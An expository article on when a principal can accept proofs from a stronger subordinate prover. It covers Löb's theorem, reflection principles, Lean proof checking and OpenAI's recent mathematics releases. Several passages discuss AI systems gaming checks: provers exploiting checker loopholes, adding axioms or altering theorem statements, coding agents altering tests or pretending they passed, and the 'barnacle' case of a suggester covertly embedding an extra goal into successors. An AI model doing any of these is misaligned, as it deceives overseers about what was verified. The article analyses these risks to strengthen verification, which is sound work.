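# Delegating proof search to a more powerful agent, and when its results can be accepted

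## The problem and the logic needed to state it

In delegated proof search, one agent, the principal, relies on theorems found by another agent or program, the subordinate prover. The principal has to decide whether to accept the results. Delegating is useful because finding a proof usually takes far more work than checking one, and because the subordinate may be faster, have more time or use assumptions that the principal lacks. But the better the subordinate is, the less of its work the principal can repeat, so the principal needs grounds for accepting results it could not have reached alone. Two theorems of mathematical logic, Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 and Martin Löb's theorem of 1955, limit what those grounds can be.

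A program P that needs no input either halts at some step or runs forever. The principal is about to build something that depends on P running forever, and it has an hour to find out whether P will. It could run P for that hour at a billion steps a second, see 3.6 trillion steps without a halt, and still not know whether P halts at the next step. An hour is also too short to check, by running P, whether it halts within its first 10¹⁸ steps, because running that many would take nearly 32 years. A one-page proof might settle either question, but someone has to find it, so the principal turns to a subordinate prover.

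### What the subordinate has, and what it hands over

Both agents reason in a theory, meaning a set of axioms and rules of inference whose proofs a program can check. The subordinate may have the same axioms as the principal and only more computing power. In that case the principal would eventually prove everything the subordinate proves, and the only problem is how long that would take.

The subordinate may also assume more than the principal does, and it can then prove theorems that the principal cannot prove with any amount of computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* gives the well-known example of Goodstein's theorem, which states that every sequence of a certain kind of natural-number sequence eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944. In 1982 Kirby and Paris showed that Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory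 of the natural numbers, does not prove it, so a principal that reasons in PA can never derive it.

These two kinds of superiority carry different risks. If the axioms are the same, the principal has to worry about mistakes and dishonesty. If the subordinate's axioms are stronger, even a careful and honest subordinate may prove a false statement, because one of the extra axioms may be false.

Suppose the subordinate has found a proof that P never halts. It can send the proof itself, a finite list of formulas ending in "P never halts", which the principal can check line by line. It can instead report that such a proof exists, perhaps with some shorter evidence for the report. The principal then needs some principle that lets it infer from the existence of the proof that P never halts. Or the subordinate can act without sending anything, connecting the principal's machinery to P because it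 has proved that P never halts. In this case the principal has to consent before anyone knows which theorems the subordinate will find or which actions they will justify.

The subject began with actions justified by proofs that the agent approving them has not seen. An agent that builds another agent, its offspring, or rewrites itself into a later version has to approve conclusions it will never inspect. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff posed the problem for agents that act on proofs in an October 2013 draft report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on the theory of safe AI. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, listed it among the institute's research topics under the name Vingean reflection, the study of reliable methods for reasoning about agents more intelligent than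 the reasoner. They also had a practical motive. People could leave part of the work of designing safer systems to early smarter-than-human systems if they could sufficiently trust those systems' research.

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the same situation as a peculiar principal-agent problem, in which the parent has all the power because it decides exactly which successor to build, but the successor also has all the power because it is so much more intelligent. For agents that share their axioms, LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* defines trust as the parent's ability to formally prove that its successor's conclusions will be true. Löb's theorem obstructs such a proof, a difficulty known as the Löbian obstacle.

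### Checking, searching, and two kinds of sentence

PA has a few axioms about zero, the successor operation, addition and multiplication, together with induction. Induction supplies one axiom for each formula φ(x), stating that if φ holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a program can recognise each one by its form. The program can therefore check any proof mechanically, and always finish, by testing whether each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference.

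A program can search for a proof by generating every possible proof in turn and stopping when one ends in the sentence it wants. The search eventually succeeds if the sentence has a proof and runs forever if it doesn't. For PA, and for every consistent theory that contains a modest amount of arithmetic, no program can tell in every case which will happen. So the fact that a subordinate has not answered yet does not show whether the sentence has a proof.

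Two small programs show why the question about P matters. One runs through all quadruples of positive whole numbers and halts when the fifth powers of the four add up to another fifth power. It halts because 27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵. If it takes the quadruples in order of their largest member, it rejects more than 13 million before reaching this one, but a person can check the equation by hand. The other program runs through positive whole numbers a, b, c and exponents n greater than 2, and halts when aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ. It never halts, by Fermat's last theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in the 1990s. After a million steps both programs are still running, so an observer sees no difference between them.

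"The fifth-powers program halts" is a Σ1 sentence, which asserts that some number passes a mechanical check. The number may code a quadruple or the complete record of a run. "The Fermat program never halts" is a Π1 sentence, which asserts that every number passes a mechanical check. The negation of a Σ1 sentence is a Π1 sentence and vice versa, so of the two possible answers about P, "P halts" is Σ1 and "P never halts" is Π1. If "P halts" is true, the step at which P halts is a witness. If "P never halts" is true, only a proof can confirm it, because running P for any finite time cannot rule out that it halts later.

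PA proves every true Σ1 sentence, a property called Σ1-completeness. For example, if P halts at step 5,000, the run up to that step is a finite calculation, and each line is an elementary fact about particular numbers that PA can prove. A much weaker theory without induction can also prove these facts. PA therefore refutes every false Π1 sentence, because some number is a counterexample and PA can verify that this number fails the check. However, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem shows that for any consistent theory of this kind, there is a true Π1 sentence that the theory does not prove.

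### Provability as a statement about numbers

The principal wants to reason about proofs as well as programs, so it needs sentences about proofs. Gödel constructed such sentences by assigning a number to every formula and every finite list of formulas. Since checking a proof is mechanical, there is an arithmetical formula Proof(p, φ) that holds exactly when the number p codes a proof of φ in the given theory. The sentence □φ abbreviates "there is a p such that Proof(p, φ)", meaning that φ has a proof in that theory. When the theory needs to be specified, it is written as a subscript, as in □_T φ. The consistency statement Con(T) is the sentence ¬□_T(0 = 1), which means that T proves no contradiction.

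In the classification by programs, □φ is a Σ1 sentence, equivalent to "the program that searches for a proof of φ halts". Con(T) is Π1, equivalent to "the program that searches T for a proof of 0 = 1 never halts". If the subordinate reports that φ has a proof, its report has the form □φ, whatever φ is about.

Let T be PA or any theory that extends it and whose axioms a program can recognise, and write T ⊢ φ for "T proves φ". Löb isolated three properties of □, now known as the derivability conditions. In the order that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* uses, they are:

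- **D1.** If T ⊢ φ, then T ⊢ □φ.
- **D2.** T ⊢ □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3.** T ⊢ □φ → □□φ.

D1 follows from Σ1-completeness, because if T proves φ, then □φ is a true Σ1 sentence, and so T proves it. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ followed by a proof of φ becomes a proof of ψ once ψ is added as the last line, and T is strong enough to prove that this always works. D3 is easy to confuse with D1, but D1 is about the theorems T actually has, while D3 is an implication that T proves. Proving D3 amounts to carrying out the argument for D1 inside T. Showing in full detail that PA satisfies the conditions is laborious, and the textbook chapter *On the Theory of Self-Reference* compares this to a mountain that its readers have to climb first.

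The list does not include a fourth condition, T ⊢ □φ → φ, where □φ → φ means that if φ has a proof, then φ is true. The principal would need this to get from "a proof exists that P never halts" to "P never halts". Logicians call the schema □φ → φ a reflection principle. Every instance of it is true for PA, since everything PA proves about the natural numbers is true. Which instances PA proves is a separate question, which Löb answered completely.

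### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that **if T ⊢ □A → A, then T ⊢ A.** The converse is trivial, since a theory that proves A also proves that anything implies A. So T proves "if A has a proof, then A" for exactly the sentences A that it proves.

The theorem came out of a question Leon Henkin asked in 1952. Gödel had worked with a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and Henkin asked whether a sentence H equivalent to its own provability, with T ⊢ H ↔ □H, is provable. Löb's 1955 paper showed that it is, since T ⊢ □H → H implies T ⊢ H. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Löb credited the general theorem to an anonymous referee, who turned out to be Henkin.

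The proof also needs the diagonal lemma. Given any formula C(x) with one free variable, the lemma shows how to mechanically construct a sentence L such that T ⊢ L ↔ C(the code number of L). The proof uses only this provable equivalence. People often describe L as asserting that it has property C itself, but that is a stronger claim than the lemma establishes.

Assume that T ⊢ □A → A. Apply the diagonal lemma to the formula "if x has a proof, then A". Norrish, in *Gödel II*, sets out the rest in ten lines:

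1. T ⊢ L ↔ (□L → A), by the diagonal lemma.
2. T ⊢ L → (□L → A), which is one half of line 1.
3. T ⊢ □(L → (□L → A)), by D1 applied to line 2.
4. T ⊢ □L → □(□L → A), by D2.
5. T ⊢ □L → (□□L → □A), by D2 again, on the right-hand side.
6. T ⊢ □L → □A, because D3 gives □L → □□L.
7. T ⊢ □L → A, from line 6 and the assumption □A → A.
8. T ⊢ L, because line 7 is the right-hand side of the equivalence in line 1.
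9. T ⊢ □L, by D1 applied to line 8.
10. T ⊢ A, from lines 7 and 9.

The argument uses the assumption only at line 7. The earlier lines hold for every sentence A, and no step depends on what A is about. Formalising the whole argument inside T gives T ⊢ □(□A → A) → □A, which is how Demski and Garrabrant state the theorem.

Suppose A is the statement "P never halts." The principal reasons in PA. To be able to accept the subordinate's result, the principal wants to prove in advance that if PA proves that P never halts, then P never halts. If it can prove this implication in PA, the ten-line argument mechanically converts that proof into a proof that P never halts, and the principal no longer needs the subordinate. If PA has no proof that P never halts, the principal cannot prove the implication either.

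PA can fail to prove □A → A even when the implication is true. Let A be "P halts", and suppose that P in fact runs for ever. PA proves no false sentence of arithmetic, so it does not prove A. This means □A is false, which makes □A → A true. But PA does not prove this implication, because if it did, it would also prove that P halts.

### Consistency, and the difference between one proof and all proofs

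Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is the special case of Löb's theorem in which A is 0 = 1. Since T refutes 0 = 1, the sentence □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1 is equivalent in T to ¬□(0 = 1), which is Con(T). If T ⊢ Con(T), then T ⊢ □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, and by Löb's theorem T ⊢ 0 = 1. So a consistent theory of this kind does not prove its own consistency. Gödel's result came first, by a different route, and Löb's theorem can also be derived from it.

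The theorem does not rule out proving that PA is consistent by other means. Gerhard Gentzen did so in 1936, using a principle of induction along an ordering much longer than the natural numbers, up to the ordinal ε₀. By the second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove that principle. Suppose, then, that P is the program that searches PA for a proof of 0 = 1. A subordinate with only the principal's own axioms will never find a proof for this P, however fast it is, but one that assumes Gentzen's principle can give one.

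Löb's argument does not apply to some definitions of provability. J. Barkley Rosser's 1936 definition counts a proof of φ only if no smaller number codes a proof of ¬φ. For a consistent theory, this gives exactly the same theorems as □, yet the theory proves that 0 = 1 has no proof in Rosser's sense. A principal gains little by switching to this definition. It must violate D2 or D3, since otherwise Löb's ten lines would apply to it, so the principal would lose a basic means of reasoning about proofs it has not seen: either the step from a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ to a proof of ψ, or the step from "φ has a proof" to "it is provable that φ has a proof".

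The principal can still use a proof that it actually holds. For any sentence A and any particular number p, T proves Proof(p, A) → A. If p codes a proof of A, then T proves A, and the implication follows. If p doesn't code a proof of A, then T can verify this by a mechanical check, so it proves ¬Proof(p, A), and the implication again follows. So T proves Proof(0, A) → A, Proof(1, A) → A, and so on for every number. But the single sentence "for every p, if p codes a proof of A, then A" is equivalent to □A → A, which T proves only if it proves A.

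The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case A = (0 = 1) to show that every instance of a general statement can be provable even when the general statement is not. For every number x, PA proves that x does not code a proof of a contradiction, but it does not prove that no number codes such a proof.

A principal that reasons in PA can therefore check any file the subordinate sends and, if it passes, conclude that P never halts. But before any file has arrived, the principal cannot prove in PA that the existence of a passing file would imply that P never halts, unless it has already found what amounts to a proof that P never halts.

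## Checking the proof that the subordinate hands over

Suppose the subordinate sends a file and claims that it is a proof, in the principal's own theory T, that P never halts. The principal runs its proof checker on the file. If every line passes, the principal has a proof in T that P never halts, just as if it had found the proof itself, and it can ignore where the file came from.

A toy version of P starts with the number 1, replaces its current number x by 3x + 2 at every step, and halts if it reaches a multiple of 4. The run begins 1, 5, 17, 53, 161. A competent subordinate sends a proof by induction that this version never halts. The number 1 is odd, and 3x + 2 is odd whenever x is odd, so every number in the run is odd and none is a multiple of 4. The proof passes the check if it is written out in full.

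A careless subordinate sends a different argument, that every number in the run after the first step leaves remainder 2 when divided by 3, so none of them is a multiple of 4. Both claims are true, but the second doesn't follow from the first, since 8 also leaves remainder 2 and is a multiple of 4. The checker rejects the file. The principal learns from the rejection that this file is not a proof, but learns nothing about whether P halts.

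### Why the finder does not matter

T proves Proof(p, φ) → φ for every particular number p, whoever chose p and whether or not it passes the check. Even a subordinate that has studied the checker's source code in order to deceive the principal has to send some particular number, and T proves the implication for that number too.

Because Löb's theorem rules out a general guarantee in advance, the principal has to wait for the file and process all of it.

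The argument also requires the file to be a proof in T. Let S be the stronger theory PA plus Gentzen's induction up to ε₀, and let p code a proof in S of Goodstein's theorem. PA can verify by calculation that p is a correct proof in S. But PA does not prove Goodstein's theorem, so it does not prove that if p is a proof in S, then the theorem holds. A principal that reasons in PA can therefore check every line of the proof and still have no reason to believe the conclusion.

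The principal can still get a weaker result. A proof is finite, so it uses only finitely many of the extra axioms. If X is the conjunction of those axioms, a mechanical procedure turns the file into a PA proof of X → φ. The principal can accept that conditional without trusting anyone, but checking the proof cannot settle whether to believe X.

### An untrusted suggester and a trusted verifier

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's draft report applies the same idea to agents that act. Each agent they study takes an action only if it has a proof that the action achieves its goal G. They divide the agent into a suggester, which proposes an action with a claimed proof, and a verifier, which checks the proof and allows the action only if the proof is valid. The suggester may search in any way, including by following hunches, recycling old proofs or running code that nobody understands. The verifier has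 to be right every time, but its job is simple. At worst, a bad suggester's proposals all fail the check and the agent does nothing.

Their illustration replaces the search program with people hired to propose actions in a virtual world. Nobody has to trust these people, because a proposal has no effect unless its proof passes. The rules of the virtual world can serve as axioms, which makes "this action achieves G" a mathematical statement. In the physical world, the axioms would have to describe machinery, weather and other people, and if that description is wrong, the agent can learn little from even a valid proof about what will happen.

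An outcome that is "at worst inaction" can still do great harm, for example when the agent's task is to keep a reactor cool. And inaction is the worst outcome only if the suggester has no way of affecting the world except through its proposals. If it runs on a computer with a network connection, it can act without submitting anything to the verifier.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff caution that the split between suggester and verifier works because logical reasoning is monotonic, meaning that further facts cannot overturn a proved conclusion. If φ follows from the axioms of T, it also follows from those axioms plus anything else. The suggester chooses which proofs the verifier sees, but withholding others cannot make a valid proof invalid. Selective evidence, however, can mislead. A lawyer who presents only the favourable facts can mislead a jury without saying anything false, so the split does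 not carry over directly to agents that reason with probabilities.

AI theorem provers now use much the same design. Most recent ones write their proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical argument. In *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving*, Requena, Letson and colleagues (2026) built a simple prover in which a language model proposes a proof and the Lean compiler tests it. If the proof fails, the model receives the error messages and tries again. A second language model reviews any proof that compiles.

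They tested variants of the proposer on 100 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam undergraduate competition problems that human experts translated into Lean. Feeding the errors back produced the largest improvement. Letting the model keep its own notes, rather than showing it its last five attempts, produced on average 7% more proofs at a 20% lower total cost. These changes to the proposer affect how many theorems the system proves and how much it spends, but not what counts as a valid proof.

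The check also lets the suggester be useful even when it is wrong most of the time. Requena and colleagues cite an open-source prover called Hilbert, which solves about 46% of PutnamBench when it gets one attempt per problem and 70% when it gets 1,840. Failed attempts use only computing time because a mechanical checker rejects them. Otherwise, someone would have to pick the one correct proof out of up to 1,840 candidates, many of them plausible.

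### The barnacle

The verifier guarantees only G. In Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's "barnacle" example, an offspring serves G and also an extra condition B that its parent did not want. Suppose the suggester proposes building an offspring that acts only when it can prove that its action achieves both G and B. Any action that achieves both also achieves G, so adding B does not cause the parent's verifier to reject the proposal.

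Suppose G requires that a warehouse stay below 5 °C all year, and B requires that one particular company sell the warehouse its electricity. Nothing in G forbids B. The condition can also outlast the suggester that introduced it. When the offspring builds a successor, its verifier accepts only a proof of both G and B, so the offspring will reject a successor that can be shown to serve only G, and every later generation will inherit the electricity requirement.

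So a suggester has more influence than "at worst inaction" implies. It cannot make the agent sacrifice G, but where many actions achieve G, it can choose among them by any standard it likes. The parent could exclude an added goal like this one by insisting that the offspring's criterion be exactly G, but the suggester could still choose, each time, the G-achieving action that also favours the same electricity company. To prevent that, someone has to write everything else the parent cares about into G, and the verifier cannot detect an omission.

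### What the principal still has to trust

A principal that checks every proof still relies on its checker, the hardware that runs it, the axioms, and the match between the formal statement and what the principal meant to ask. AI provers have made each of these harder to rely on, though not equally.

The usual way to make a checker trustworthy is to make it small. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, traces this idea to two early systems, Stanford LCF and Edinburgh LCF. Proof assistants since then have kept a small logical kernel that mechanically checks every step, surrounded by a much larger body of software that helps people write proofs. In Lean, for example, automated proof procedures called tactics may be long and full of mistakes, but they only construct a proof object, which the kernel checks from scratch. If a faulty tactic constructs an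 invalid proof, the kernel rejects it. The proof assistant thus contains, in effect, its own suggester and verifier.

Proof checking has worked on a large scale. Yao lists the four-colour theorem, formalised in the proof assistant Coq, and the seL4 operating-system kernel, verified in Isabelle. By 2025 mathlib, the shared library of mathematics for Lean, held more than two million lines. Users of mathlib don't have to trust its many contributors to reason correctly, but they still have to read its definitions to know what its theorems mean.

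A bug in the kernel is much more serious than a bug in a tactic, because it might let through a proof of 0 = 1, from which every statement follows. A human mathematician who wants to prove a theorem and knows nothing of the kernel's code is very unlikely to run into such a bug, but a trained prover may be more likely to. Yao notes that developers who train provers by reinforcement learning typically use a simple success signal on completed proofs as the reward. Such training favours whatever the checker accepts, including a loophole if one is easier to reach than a proof.

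The principal can reduce the risk by running the file through a second, independently written checker, or through one that has been proved correct. Hardware faults are easier to deal with. The principal can repeat the check on another machine, where a memory error that turned a rejection into an acceptance is unlikely to recur.

### Axioms, placeholders and altered statements

A Lean file can compile without proving what it appears to prove. The simplest way is to use the keyword *sorry*, a placeholder for an unwritten part of the proof, which Lean accepts with a warning. A file can also declare a new axiom. If the axiom is the theorem itself, or something equivalent to it, the rest of the proof is trivial, and the kernel accepts it because it is valid given that axiom. As with the sentence X above, such a file establishes only a conditional, which a reader may mistake for an unconditional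 theorem.

Requena and colleagues' compiler stage therefore rejects any proof that contains a placeholder or an additional axiom. Their reviewer, the second language model, then looks for problems these tests miss, including changes the prover has made to the theorem and metaprogramming tricks. Lean's proof procedures are Lean programs, so a submitted file can run code while it compiles, and some code can make the file compile without a complete proof of the intended theorem.

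This arrangement relies on a language model reviewer for part of the verification. The reviewer can only reject, so it cannot admit a file that the compiler has refused. But where only the reviewer checks for an altered statement, the guarantee depends on the model reading the file correctly, and this is a weaker guarantee than a kernel check.

A mechanical comparison is safer. The developer gasstationmanager (2026) noted in *Updates* that many people who now produce Lean proofs with AI are new to the language and may not know the pitfalls of trusting a proof because it compiles. His template keeps the theorem statements in a separate directory, and two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, verify the proofs against them. The prover can write anything in its own files, as long as the result proves the statement in the protected file.

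Even then, the principal may accept more than it realises. Lean's logic is considerably stronger than PA. For instance, it proves that PA is consistent, which PA itself does not. A principal that reasons in PA and believes every theorem that passes Lean's kernel has in practice adopted Lean's axioms. Most mathematicians would readily adopt them, since their ordinary work assumes about as much, but this is still a decision about axioms that checking a proof with the kernel does not settle.

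No program can compare the protected statement with an intention that nobody has written down. Suppose the principal wants to know whether aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has a solution in positive whole numbers with n greater than 2, and it writes the question in Lean using the type of natural numbers, which includes 0. Unless the principal excludes 0, a prover can answer that there is a solution, because 0³ + 1³ = 1³. The proof is correct and the kernel accepts it, but it doesn't answer the intended question, which Fermat's last theorem settles in the negative. A statement can also go wrong by having hypotheses that contradict one another. It is then vacuously true, and any competent prover will find the contradiction.

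The same problem arises with software. Yao gave language models 423 specifications and asked them to write Lean programs and prove that each met its specification. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 95%, with up to 50 model calls per specification. He contrasts this method with ordinary testing, where coding agents have altered the tests, hard-coded the expected answers or pretended that tests had passed. A kernel makes pretending much harder. But if the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and this is easy to prove. As provers improve, a larger share of the remaining mistakes will probably be in the specifications.

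For this reason gasstationmanager also set up a registry, VibeRegistry, where human experts can sign off on the statements. Checking the statements is far less work than reading the proofs, but it still requires someone who understands the subject, and the principal has to trust that expert's judgement.

### A checked proof that does not match its paper

OpenAI's announcement about the Navier–Stokes equations shows another kind of mismatch. The problem is whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had found a case in which a solution breaks down, and published a paper with Lean code. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, OpenAI said that the model took about 88 hours to solve the problem and that formalisation and verification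 took another 17.

OpenAI's repository describes the Lean code as a formalisation of the results in the paper. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) compares the two and concludes that the code is not a faithful translation, so the successful Lean check does not guarantee that the written proof is correct. For example, the paper claims a stronger estimate in Lemma 8.6 than the Lean code proves.

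This does not mean that the result is false. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the team that showed the mismatch, thinks the Lean code accurately reflects a solution to the problem, but a different one from the solution in the paper. OpenAI said that its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

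Whether this matters depends on what the principal wants. If it only wants to know that the theorem is true, it needs the final Lean statement to express the Navier–Stokes problem correctly, and it can ignore the paper. If it wants to use Lemma 8.6 in its own argument, the Lean check doesn't support the lemma as the paper states it. A mathematician learning the method from the paper is studying an argument that no kernel has checked.

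### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI has published enough checked and unchecked results to allow some comparison. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, each with a Lean proof. The company said that each result solved a long-standing open problem or made substantial progress on it. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026), a company blog post written from an outsider's perspective, does not claim to be qualified to assess the mathematics, but it does discuss how the results are guaranteed.

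Quartz (2026) reported that the repository contained no *sorry* and concluded from this that every step was fully verified. The absence of *sorry* alone does not establish that, because a proof could still rely on an added axiom. It does rule out the most common gap, and anyone can make the remaining checks because the files are public.

The release of 6 October was much larger and less uniform. OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, where a family may include a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalisation. OpenAI warned that some of the results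 without one could contain errors, and it promised in a statement reported by Business Standard to add formalisations as they became available.

The first errors came to light within a day of the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction on which two others depended. OpenAI withdrew all three and revised fourteen more, repairing proofs, correcting claims and clarifying hypotheses, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The kernel normally catches a wrong sign in a formal proof because some later step fails, but in a written proof the mistake remains until a reader notices it, and other papers can build on it in the meantime.

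Readers have trouble keeping up with the manuscripts. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London who works with Lean, went through thirty of them in his own field of number theory. Infobae reports that only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean verification. He expected the results to take time to be accepted. Months earlier, OpenAI had itself acknowledged that correctness is hard to establish without expert review, in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), an account of its model's attempts at ten research-level problems.

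Without a check, a mathematician relies on what is known about the source. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) quotes Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University as saying that if a stranger had emailed him some of these texts, he would probably have deleted them. That is a sensible way to treat long unverified proofs from strangers, but checking by a kernel makes such a judgement unnecessary. The article also reports that Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is worried about the more than half that have no Lean verification.

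Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, which the company says number in the thousands. That list would not affect the truth of results that have a complete Lean proof of the right statement, because no number of failures elsewhere can undo a valid proof. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff rely on this property, called monotonicity. The list would be evidence about the other results, because a reader who knew how often the model fails, and how often it presents a failure as a success, could estimate how many of the unchecked manuscripts are wrong. Infobae reports that Alex Townsend of Cornell University thought OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first. On this reasoning he was right, since the two groups require different kinds of trust.

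On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, a framework that underlies much of particle physics, exists in the mathematical sense. The proof is 1,147 pages long. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI has kept it private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it, and that the committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Until then, outsiders cannot check the result because they have no file to run through a checker.

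## Accepting a report that a proof exists

An outsider would first doubt whether the Yang–Mills proof exists. Suppose the principal has settled that doubt about its own subordinate's proof of a theorem φ in a theory S. The principal now knows □_S φ, meaning that φ is provable in S, but it doesn't know any number p that codes the proof. It still has to get from □_S φ to φ.

To accept φ on a report that a theory S proves it, the delegating agent needs to know that if S proves φ, then φ is true. By Löb's theorem, the agent can't prove this from its own axioms, even if S is its own theory, unless it can already prove φ. It therefore has to assume something about S, and how much depends on the form of φ.

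### Local and uniform reflection

The local reflection principle for S is the collection of all sentences □_S φ → φ, one for each sentence φ. *Reflection principles, propositional proof systems, and theories* (2020) explains the name: each of these axioms concerns a single proposition. The uniform reflection principle has one axiom for each formula φ(x) with a free variable:

∀x (□_S φ(x) → φ(x)).

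Here □_S φ(x) means that S proves the sentence obtained by writing the numeral for x into φ.

Local and uniform reflection differ when the subordinate reports on infinitely many sentences at once. Let Q be a program that takes a number as input, let φ(x) be "Q halts on input x", and suppose the principal knows that S proves φ(x) for every x. Local reflection lets the principal conclude φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on, each from a different axiom. Any proof is finite and can use only finitely many of those axioms, so the principal cannot derive "Q halts on every input" this way, whereas uniform reflection lets it do so in one step.

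A principal can also adopt either principle for only some sentences, such as the Σ1 sentences, which gives Σ1 reflection for S. Arithmetic can define truth for sentences up to any fixed level of complexity, so the uniform version of Σ1 reflection can be written as the single sentence "every Σ1 sentence that S proves is true". Full uniform reflection remains an infinite list of sentences because no arithmetical formula defines truth for all arithmetical sentences.

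The table gives the assumption that justifies accepting each kind of report, provided that S contains basic arithmetic and a program can recognise its axioms.

| What S proves | What the principal assumes about S | Worked example |
|---|---|---|
| A claim that a finite calculation settles | Con(S), or nothing if the principal does the calculation | "P halts within 10¹⁸ steps." If this were false, S could verify the whole run and refute the claim, so S would be inconsistent. |
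| Π1: a program never halts | Con(S) | "Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes." If some even number were an exception, S could verify that by calculation, and would contradict itself. |
| Σ1: a program halts | Σ1 reflection | "The search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA halts." The consistent theory PA + ¬Con(PA) proves this, and it is false. |
| Every input has an output | Uniform Σ1 reflection | "Every Goodstein sequence reaches 0." S proves this for each starting number, and reflection makes each of those theorems true. |
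| A more complex arithmetical sentence | Reflection for sentences of that form | "Only finitely many even numbers are not the sum of two primes." If there were infinitely many exceptions, S might be unable to prove it, so a false report need not lead to a contradiction. |

### Reports that a program never halts

Write the Π1 sentence φ as ∀x θ(x), where θ(x) is the mechanical check, and suppose that S proves φ and is consistent. The principal can then argue as follows:

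1. Suppose φ is false. Then some number n fails the check.
2. The failure is a finite calculation, and S contains enough arithmetic to carry it out, so S ⊢ ¬θ(n).
3. S also proves ∀x θ(x), so S ⊢ θ(n).
4. S therefore proves a contradiction, which Con(S) rules out. So φ is true.

A principal that reasons in PA can carry out this argument. Only step 2 needs care, because it uses the Σ1-completeness of S, which PA can prove in the same way it proves D3 about itself. So PA + Con(S) proves □_S φ → φ for every Π1 sentence φ.

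The principal needs at least Con(S) to accept any Π1 sentence reported as provable in S, because 0 = 1 counts as a trivial Π1 sentence and reflection for it is Con(S). *Properties of Selector Proofs* (Gadsby, 2025) uses this equivalence between consistency and Π1 reflection throughout.

The argument doesn't require the axioms of S to be true. The subordinate may believe in infinite sets that the principal considers fictional. As long as the axioms for those sets don't lead to a contradiction, if the subordinate proves that a program will run forever, then the program does run forever.

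### Reports that a program halts

The same argument fails for a Σ1 sentence. If "P halts" is false, then "P never halts" is a true Π1 sentence that S may be unable to prove. In that case, S can prove "P halts" and still be consistent.

Let S be PA plus the axiom that PA is inconsistent, ¬Con(PA). If S proved a contradiction, PA would prove Con(PA), and by the second incompleteness theorem a consistent PA does not. So S is consistent. But S proves from its extra axiom that the program searching PA for a proof of 0 = 1 halts. The program never halts, so a principal that accepted the report because S is consistent would accept a falsehood.

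The principal might try to expose the error by asking at which step the program halts. For every number n, S proves that the program has not halted by step n, so the subordinate never has a number to give. *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) shows that adding all these facts to S together still produces no contradiction. The resulting theory has a model, a structure in which all its axioms hold, and in that model some object codes a proof of 0 = 1. The object is a non-standard number, larger than every ordinary number, so it does not correspond to any proof that anyone could write down.

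The same subordinate is reliable when it reports that a program never halts. S is consistent, so every Π1 sentence it proves is true. A principal that assumes Con(PA) can work out in advance that S is consistent and that the subordinate's report about the search program is wrong.

For Σ1 reports, the principal needs Σ1 reflection, which is equivalent to a stronger kind of consistency called 1-consistency. *The Reduction Property Revisited* (2019) defines a theory as n-consistent if it remains consistent when one adds every true Πn sentence, and relates the restricted reflection principles to these levels of consistency. PA + ¬Con(PA) is not 1-consistent, because Con(PA) is a true Π1 sentence and adding it produces a contradiction.

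The principal can often avoid the assumption by asking the subordinate at which step P halts and then running P to that step. The assumption matters when the run is too long to repeat, or when the subordinate has proved that P halts but doesn't know when.

### Reports about every input

Goodstein's theorem, which PA does not prove, is the standard example of a sentence of the form "every input has an output". To build a Goodstein sequence, write the starting number as a sum of powers of 2, then do the same with the exponents, and with their exponents, until no number larger than 2 appears. Change every 2 to a 3 and subtract 1. Write the result in the same way with powers of 3, change every 3 to a 4, subtract 1, and continue.

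The Goodstein sequence starting from 3 = 2 + 1 is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0. The one starting from 4 = 2² begins 4, 26, 41, 60, 83 and takes more than 10^121,000,000 steps to reach 0. A principal cannot compute that many terms to find out whether the sequence reaches 0.

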